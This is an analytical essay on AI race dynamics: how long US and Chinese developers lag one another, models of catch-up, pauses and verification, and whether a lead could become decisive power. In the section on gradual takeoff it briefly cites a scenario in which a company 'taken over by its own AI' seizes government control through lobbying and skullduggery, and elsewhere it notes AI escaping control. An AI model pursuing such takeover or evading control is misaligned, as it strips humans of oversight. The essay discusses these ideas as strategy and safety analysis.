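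Given this difference in resources, a lag of six to eight months is surprisingly small. DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the training computation, by Epoch's estimates, although the one for GPT-5 is speculative. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, those gains would account for a factor of 2.2 over that period, leaving a factor of about three unexplained. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the gains would account for a factor of five and leave little unexplained. More computation also doesn't guarantee a better model. Grok 4 scored three points lower than GPT-5, although xAI trained it with more than seven times as much computation, according to an equally speculative Epoch estimate.

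Chip export rules may widen the gap. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for the chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each new model were as far behind on release day as before, doubling the wait from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag, because the company's latest model would on average be three months older. The effect could be larger, since a company with fewer chips would probably also train weaker models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*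 (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can help weaker developers catch up. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters quoted one unnamed US official who considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who considered it one factor among several. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it has narrowed the gap.

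The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense, because safeguards on American companies' public models block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But it wouldn't explain why Kimi K3 is also weak at hard mathematics, which these safeguards don't restrict. Followers can't distill a model that its developer keeps private, so if Anthropic and OpenAI stop releasing their best models, followers will lose this source of progress as well.

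Hiring is harder to assess. Someone who moves between companies brings knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed, which may be one reason the leading American companies stay so close. Stanford's AI Index reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent. That could slowly erode the American advantage, but the figure doesn't measure how many experts are leaving for Chinese companies, and it can't be converted into months of lead.

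Theft could close the gap fastest. A rival that copied a model's trained parameters would match that model in a day if it had the chips to run it, but it would still have to learn how to build the next one. The AI Futures Project judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't secure enough to stop major criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. It thought the parameters might be better protected than the companies' other secrets.

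## Models of whether a lead grows or closes, and how it changes rivals' choices

The gap in ability between two developers equals the progress the leader made during the follower's lag, so the same lag means a larger gap when AI improves faster. Suppose a follower stays six months behind. At the ECI's usual pace of 14 points a year, the leader is ahead by 7 points. If both developers improve twice as fast, the gap is 14 points. At ten times the usual pace, it is 70 points, which would previously have taken five years to gain. For comparison, 44 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, from Claude Fable 5.2.

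When the leader speeds up, the capability gap widens gradually, and a six-month lag has its full effect only after the leader has kept up the new pace for six months. In Gan's illustrative 18-month takeoff, a six-month lag equals 6 percent of the distance from AC to TED-AI at the start, 10 percent after six months, 20 percent after a year and 71 percent at the end. The follower would still reach TED-AI six months after the leader. Ord thinks the wider gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, but whether it does depends on how much the leader can do in six months with much better AI.

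The lag may also change. If the leader doubles its speed by using AI that it keeps to itself, while the follower continues at the old pace, a six-month lag becomes nine months within a year and the gap triples. But a wider gap also gives the follower more to copy. When both sides race in Gan's model, copying has the slightly stronger effect. By the end of the takeoff, the lag has fallen from six months to about five while the gap has grown from 6 percent of the distance to about 65 percent, so a shorter lag doesn't always mean that the follower is closing in.

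### How long a lead lasts if the leader stops

Gan's formula for the catch-up time, ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, follows from the follower's speed, *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, with the gap at *G*₀, the follower's speed falls exponentially at the rate *δ*, from *a* + *δG*₀ to *a* when the gap closes. The starting speed is 1 + *u* times the final speed, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start, so catching up takes ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months.

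If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader, its lag is the time it would need to cover the gap at its starting speed, or *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

which depends only on *u*. With no diffusion the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. Gan's calibration has diffusion supplying 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, which makes *u* about 4.4. The ratio is then 5.4 × 1.69 / 4.4, or about 2.1, so a six-month lead lasts about a year.

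Gan started from a six-month lead that lasts a year and worked out how much diffusion those two figures implied, so the calculation is not evidence that such a lead would last that long. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. The same formula implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight. The 18-month takeoff is also the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, and that research is ten times as fast with AI at the TED-AI level as with AI at the AC level.

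Gan's calibration implies a research pace for the follower that looks too low if the follower is China. The follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's pace, which by Gan's rule takes only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. China would then have about 11 percent of the leader's computing power, enough by the same rule for a third of its research pace. Putting one third into Gan's equations, with the same lag and starting speed, cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight and a half. It could be shorter still if China pooled its chips while American companies went on competing with one another, an objection that Parrack considers.

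Assuming no diffusion, a follower with the same computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up, one with half as much needs six, and one with a quarter needs eight. Anthropic and OpenAI are much more alike than the United States and China are, so neither could count on a year before the other caught up, even if it had a six-month lead.

The leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, because copying alone can't take the follower past the leader. In Gan's calibration, the leader could cut the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 50 percent to just under 1 percent and never fall behind. With the stronger follower that Parrack's figure suggests, it would need about 5.6 percent. In both cases its lead would shrink, so it couldn't later stop for as long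 without being overtaken.

Governments and companies could try to make the lead last longer. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the time the follower takes to catch up, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Better security at AI companies is the obvious way to reduce diffusion, and chip controls are the obvious way to slow the follower's research. A 10 percent cut to either adds about 0.6 months, so the choice mostly depends on which is easier to cut. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing.

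### Spending a lead on safety

A leader with time to spare could use it to study its models, improve its security and test ways of keeping AI under control before building anything more capable. In Gan's model, each country's safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe at every later level of AI. A year of research at the usual funding reduces that chance to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

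| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races too | 80 percent |
| Pauses for a year and uses the computing power to serve customers | 71 percent |
| Puts 5 percent of its computing power into capabilities research and 25 percent into safety throughout | 41 percent |
| Pauses for a year and moves its capabilities computing into safety | 29 percent |

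The time helps much more when the leader spends it on safety research than when it only waits. But these percentages are the output of a scenario, not forecasts. The AI Futures Project started from its own judgments that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and that strict safety rules would cut this to 40 percent. The model provides no evidence against the view that a year of safety research would achieve very little, or that the danger is small to begin with.

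The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI, perhaps because that country uses its AI to stop the other from causing a disaster. If the follower also completes its takeoff, the year spent on safety lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent. Making its own AI safe therefore does little to reduce the risk unless the leader can also make its rival's AI safe, by sharing what it has learned or by force.

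The leader could also need far more time than its lead provides. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, even a leader that uses its whole lead for safety will not make the risk very small, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

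The disagreement over how long safety work will take matters more than the exact catch-up time. Whether the lead lasts eight months or twelve makes little difference to someone who thinks the work will take a decade, or to someone who thinks it will take three months.

Amodei also thinks a lead can give a company influence over safety, because rivals that compete with it for staff and customers are more likely to copy its safety practices. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a company that races to gain this influence leaves everyone less time to work on safety.

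### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently put a small part of this into practice. On 30 November, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company was delaying its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

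*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's trained parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

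Lifland's estimate is far smaller. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying only one training run, so its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

The same group has estimated the effect of several stronger measures. Some use a waiting period, during which a company can't use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests the law should start with 60 to 90 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

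| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for SAR and 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for SAR and 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI |
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

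These are rough medians from a forecasting model that had badly underestimated the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers. A waiting period slows every cycle of the feedback loop, and a cap removes chips that research needs, while a late training run lets the loop continue.

If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic gained six weeks to improve its security and lost only a few days of progress. That is a good trade, especially since better security also makes it harder for rivals to steal the next model. But it is hard to call the loss of a few days a substantial sacrifice of the company's research lead. The delay could do more harm commercially, because customers may have to wait longer for the new model. Anthropic also has little or no lead over OpenAI, so the delay risks putting it slightly behind.

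Gan's model is a reason to be careful with waiting periods that only one country adopts. In the model, a waiting period means that researchers can use only AI from some months earlier. This makes the leader's own takeoff safer, but when a foreign rival is racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up somewhat at that point. A limit on monthly risk has the same effect and raises the chance to 97 percent. Stopping early or going slower throughout does better in the model.

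### When rivals prefer to race

The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by betraying the other, although both would be better off cooperating. In the version that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents and disputes, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gains a country one point if its rival holds back and two if its rival races, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

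The argument that racing is urgent assumes that the loser would suffer badly, usually because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also assumes that the rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both assumptions. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

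The risk of losing control of AI affects a country's choice to race, but holding back doesn't remove that risk, because a rival's AI that escapes control would harm the country too. It therefore has to compare the risk its own racing would add with the chance of winning that racing would give it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of this choice. In it, developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine whether disaster follows. Developers are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. The risk of disaster rises with the number of competitors and with how much better it is to win than to lose. Surprisingly, developers can be safer when they know less about one another's progress, because a developer that doesn't know its rival is close behind may not think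 the extra risk worthwhile.

In that model, disaster is never worse than losing to one's worst enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction and replaces the sliding scale of precautions with a choice between racing and pausing. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

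In their model, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. Losing control of superintelligence costs both countries *C*. A winner that raced loses control 15 percent of the time, and one that paused never does. A country that races while its rival pauses is more likely to win, but less so when uncertainty, *σ*, is high.

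Each country compares its expected payoffs from racing and pausing. If the rival pauses, a country with a probability *q* of losing an equal contest should also pause when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

If the rival races, the corresponding threshold is higher, because pausing then makes defeat much more likely. For two evenly matched countries, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | A mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches | Each side pauses whatever its rival does once *C* reaches |
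|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

With the values in the top row, both countries race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. Above 8.9 times, both pause. Between those thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it doesn't, so inspections and diplomacy could decide the outcome. With a smaller prize or more uncertainty, pausing becomes attractive at a lower level of harm from losing control.

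A large lead makes a pause more attractive to the leader and less attractive to the follower. Suppose the leader would win an equal contest nine times out of ten, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. Once *C* reaches about 1, the leader pauses regardless of what its rival does, because it can expect to win without taking risks. The follower keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.7, because taking risks is its best chance of winning.

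In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. In the model, the other way to persuade the follower is to reduce *W*, for instance by credibly promising to share the benefits of superintelligence.

### What drives the moratorium result

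The 15 percent risk matters more than the model makes it appear. The authors chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers, but they also used it to set how much speed a country gains by racing, so assuming a smaller risk automatically shrinks that gain. In the model, a government that put the risk at 1 percent would join a mutual pause once *C* reached 3.8. If the risk were 1 percent but racing still brought the original gain in speed, *C* would have to reach about 38.

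Two governments could agree that losing control would be a catastrophe and still disagree about pausing, because one thinks loss of control is unlikely. Someone who counts human extinction as thousands of times worse than losing a race would want to pause even if the chance of losing control were 1 percent, while a government that thinks mostly about the next few years might not.

The paper also describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations one of the two countries always builds it. A higher *σ* only makes the winner harder to predict and racing less useful. The model thus shows that a country has less reason to race when racing does little to improve its chances of winning, which is unsurprising. To account for the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence, the model would need a separate outcome in which neither country does.

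The assumption that a pause removes all the risk also favours pausing. In the model, each country chooses only once, and the contest ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might still build its own superintelligence, which would make winning less valuable and leave everyone in danger for longer.

They argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, citing polls, open letters by researchers and the founding of national AI safety institutes since 2023. This is some evidence that officials' estimates of *C* are rising. But much of it comes from American polls and campaigns, and a mutual pause requires the Chinese government to be worried as well.

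### How long a mutual pause could last

Gan models two countries that have agreed to stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Each can secretly break the agreement. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

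"In time" means before the cheating follower overtakes the paused leader. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to overtake. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can move faster. It would need 8.6 months after one year of honest pausing and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country's AI would have improved during that time.

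Inspectors with less time to catch a cheat have to look harder, which costs more. In the example, inspections good enough to deter cheating initially cost each country about 0.86 of the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The cost rises to equal the whole gain 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. From then on, neither country has a reason to continue the pause.

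| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't begin |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't begin |

Cheaper inspection helps most. If inspections cost half as much, even a follower with equal computing power could join an agreement. Limiting the number of new chips during a pause would address the problem more directly, because the growing stock of chips shortens the time to respond.

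Gan says that no evidence guided the values placed on survival and control, so the 18.9 months shouldn't be read as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Whatever numbers one chooses, the time to respond will shrink if chips keep accumulating and a cheat can use them. The agreement could still survive if inspection became cheap enough quickly enough. Deterrence in this sense is also weak protection, because at the minimum level of inspection, a country that decided to cheat anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

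*Racing to the Precipice* suggests a drawback to inspections under an agreement between two countries, because in its model knowing more about a rival makes the race more dangerous. Inspectors who count chips and check training runs would probably also learn how close the two countries were in AI development. This matters less while the agreement holds, but if it broke down, both sides would start racing with a much better idea of each other's position.

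A threat to resume development must also be believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, under which an open race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of inspection could deter it from cheating. A race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable only after about six months of safety research.

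The model also assumes that overtaking the leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader, but then slows down because it has nothing left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches TED-AI first, less than four months later. The follower would have gained from cheating only if it could use its temporary lead to do lasting damage to the leader's position before then.

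## Whether a lead could become decisive power

A country that falls behind in AI still has its army, its factories and perhaps its nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader has to use its better AI to overcome all of these before the follower catches up. Amadori and colleagues describe the usual argument in three steps: automated research puts the leader too far ahead in AI for anyone to catch up, the AI invents new weapons, and the weapons let the leader disarm its opponents without much loss to itself. The argument also needs a step between the last two, in which the leader builds and deploys the weapons.

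| Link | How long it might take | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI far better than the follower's | Several months to more than a decade after AI automates AI research | Too few chips, theft, loss of control |
| New weapons, hacking tools or industrial methods | Perhaps days for software, much longer for anything that needs physical experiments | Failed tests, missing materials |
| Deployment at scale | One to six years for a data centre or chip factory at today's speeds | Slow construction, slow institutions |
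| Neutralizing nuclear retaliation | Unknown | Surviving submarines and mobile launchers |

If each of the four links had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have only a 24 percent chance of holding. But the leader could try several routes at once, and they differ a great deal. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale suggests asking what materials each route needs, what could counter it, and how long someone would have to control a superintelligence to complete it. For example, nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer.

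### Why a few months might be enough

Bostrom's argument is mainly about timing. An AI that became superintelligent months before any other might have enough time to deal with potential rivals and establish a *singleton*, according to a 2020 blog post summarizing his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

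Bostrom thought that whether a lead could become decisive power depended largely on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else started, while if it lasted decades, several developers would go through it at the same time. Current estimates range from several months to more than a decade, mostly between these cases. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that even a six-month takeoff would probably involve both. China is perhaps four to nine months behind, which is about as long as a very fast takeoff would last, so the United States could conceivably finish before China began.

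Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military case in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects a country with superintelligence to have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year technological lead that he credits for the American-led victory in the Gulf War.

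At ten times the normal pace, a lead of one to three years is worth 10 to 30 years of ordinary progress, so the comparison is reasonable if he is right about the pace. It doesn't work for today's leads, because six months at that pace is worth only five years. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years, military research would have to go 40 times as fast as normal.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a shorter lead could be decisive, because in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. The side ahead might then win without a new generation of tanks and aircraft, by hacking that shuts down its rival's forces or by swarms of small drones that threaten to kill the rival's leaders. Hacking seems more plausible on such a short timescale, because copying software doesn't require a factory. But a follower only a few months behind would also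 be using AI to find and fix flaws in its own software, and it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

### Whether a gradual takeoff would be enough

Many people who doubt that one developer could dominate expect AI to progress more like the Industrial Revolution, with many countries and companies advancing together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this view, but with progress 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world.

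He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed for this shrinks from 30 years to between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology.

Kokotajlo later described a serious mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. For example, a leader might have secrets that its rivals would need three years to discover, but need a 30-year lead to dominate them. If all research became ten times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, but the rivals could discover the same secrets in about four months. The leader would still have only about a tenth of the lead it needs.

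To keep a three-year lead through that acceleration, the leader would need ten times as many secrets. This is possible if it makes nearly all the discoveries it uses and keeps them secret. But if 90 percent of its new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration helps both sides equally, and the lead in time becomes much shorter.

The leading AI companies now keep their strongest models and much of their research private, so their situation is closer to the case where the lead lasts. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain decisive power. He thought the company, probably already taken over by its own AI, could gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it.

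Secrecy would have to hold up against foreign intelligence agencies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects against the best-resourced states. In 2025 people generally put AI companies at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought a few months of quick fixes were very unlikely to raise them to level four or five. Until companies reach those levels, a capable rival could erase the lead by stealing the model.

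### How long it takes to build an advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dominance might depend on the size of the gap between AIs, rather than on one AI crossing a threshold that the others haven't reached. If AI improves in many small steps, AI at level 30 might easily overwhelm a country with AI at level 15 but have little advantage over one with AI at level 29. A follower could then stay safe by keeping fairly close, even if it never took the lead.

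They also cite the researchers Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who expect military strength to depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A superintelligent AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but someone would still have to manufacture millions of them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) gives 2.5 to 6.5 years as the time needed to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Robots working around the clock could shorten these times, but existing factories would have to build the first generation of robots.

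How fast factories and robots can build more of themselves therefore matters as much as the speed of research. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that physical capital would double in about a year after AGI. If both countries start from the same industrial base and grow at that rate, a six-month head start gives the leader only 1.4 times the follower's capacity. If capital doubles every month, the same head start gives 64 times the follower's capacity. Forethought later considered faster doubling more plausible, because a software explosion could produce much better AI before the industrial growth began.

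New weapons need testing as well. Simulations can replace some tests, but only where the AI already understands the relevant physics and the enemy's equipment well. A leader in a hurry could skip tests, but might then find out during a war that a weapon doesn't work.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful applications and from adopting them, and they expect adoption to be slow because people and institutions have to change how they work. An army with a powerful new model would still need to reorganize its units and learn when to trust the model's advice. On this view, a country that uses slightly older AI throughout its economy and armed forces could be more powerful than the country that invented the best AI.

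The slow-adoption view describes how most organizations have used AI so far, but it is less convincing for AI that could plan and run the reorganization needed to adopt it. A government that feared conquest would also have a much stronger reason to hurry than an ordinary company does, and cyberweapons may need hardly any wider adoption of AI. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would produce a dominant army than to doubt that it would produce one devastating attack.

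### Nuclear retaliation

A country that can devastate a rival still lacks decisive power if the rival can destroy its cities in return. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, therefore distinguish two levels of advantage. *Subnuclear dominance* lets a country subdue its enemies in other ways but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact. A *strategic monopoly* removes the deterrent too, leaving rivals at the leader's mercy.

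A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure would be an example of subnuclear dominance. It would be an enormous advantage, but using it would be dangerous because a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate with its missiles. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by pimpale, explains that to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy, a country would have to destroy almost all of its missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines at the same time. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones might slip into enemy territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. If robot factories could also build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, the attacker could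 shoot down any missiles that survived. Hendrycks and colleagues consider similar possibilities, along with AI-generated deceptions that would leave the enemy unsure what was happening.

"Almost all" is a demanding standard. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, including submarines, and each attempt to destroy one succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number left |
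|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent | 5 |
| 99 percent | 37 percent | 1 |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 0.1 |

In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent. A new sensor might reveal every launcher or miss a whole class of them, so both complete success and serious failure would be more likely than the table shows. Missile defence would help, but if five launchers survived and fired 20 warheads between them, a defence that stopped 90 percent would still let two through on average. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the prospect of losing even one major city deters the United States from a war with China that it might otherwise win.

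Submarines are probably the hardest part of the problem. They can move and hide in a huge volume of water, and better analysis can locate one only if some sensor has detected a trace of it. The leader might therefore need to place new sensors across whole oceans, which would take time and might be noticed by its rivals. Nobody has shown how long submarines could stay hidden from superintelligent AI, so Aschenbrenner's confidence that it would be "no contest" goes well beyond the evidence.

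The attacker also couldn't test the whole plan without carrying it out, though it could test individual sensors and drones. A president would have to risk the country's cities on an AI's assurance that it had found every submarine. A cautious leader might never take that risk, even if the AI really could win.

In the meantime, rivals could disperse their launchers, build more warheads or prepare to fire at the first sign of an attack, none of which requires advanced AI. These steps would make a disarming strike harder, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that they would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. A country might take these steps merely because it believed that its rival's AI could find its weapons. The danger could therefore come well before anyone had a strategic monopoly, and even if nobody ever got one.

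### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until every other economy was tiny in comparison. When all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought argues that AI could change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and more workers. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger. In Forethought's simplest version, output follows

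Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. A larger economy grows faster, so its share of the world economy rises. If one trading bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and everyone else forms another with 40 percent, the larger bloc's share reaches 86 percent by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world alone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded freely with one another. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought suggests that the United States might reach about 70 percent if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. The United States and its allies already produce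 more than half.

However, no country makes everything it needs. Forethought considers a case in which suddenly ending trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leading country might accept that loss if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

Forethought sees the spread of technology to other countries as a bigger obstacle to keeping a lead. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials around the world. An American company might sell AI that showed German workers how to build robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. American companies would compete to make such sales. To prevent this spread, the US government would have to block many of them, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks that would take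 a large, coordinated effort, most likely by a group that had seized power or by the United States and its allies acting together against authoritarian countries.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads vanish within months, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. But percentage gaps are a poor guide to how many months one country's models lag behind the other's. They are also little help in predicting how quickly robots or chipmaking machines would spread, since nobody can copy those by downloading them.

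In Sytsma's model, an economic lead can grow even without recursive self-improvement. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI use and hardware. In one example, AI is worth only about as much as a human worker, and each gap would shrink by about 18 percent a year on its own. But using AI widely generates data that improve it, better AI gets wider use, and the profits pay for more hardware. When these effects are strong enough, the gaps grow for 20 years.

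The strength of the feedback in that example is assumed, because no data exist on it. In many of Sytsma's other simulations, the follower catches up. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its owners can control it. Its most useful finding is that a follower gets much more for its effort if it acts while the gap is small. When the gap comes from self-improving AI, the follower can usually do little once it has opened up.

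A single company could conceivably outgrow the world too, though Forethought considers it unlikely. The company would need to monopolize advanced AI and then acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined. Starting with $1 trillion of capital, it would pass the rest of the world's $400 trillion after nine doublings. That would take nine months if its capital doubled every month, but nine years if it doubled every year, by which time other companies would probably have caught up in AI.

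A country could make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming resources in space before others caught up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first captured most of the rest could have far more energy than everyone on the planet combined. Forethought doesn't settle whether one country could claim a larger share of these resources than its share of the world economy.

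All of this leaves out how other countries would respond as they became irrelevant. In a discussion of the article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow everyone else as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. That is a demanding condition. Economic growth may break no international rules, but a rival that expected to be powerless within a few years would have much the same reason to intervene as one that expected an attack.

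### Whether the winner would control what it built

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They grant the assumption that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other country's armed forces. If so, it could presumably defeat its owner's forces too, and a government that lost control of it would be in as much danger as one that lost the race.

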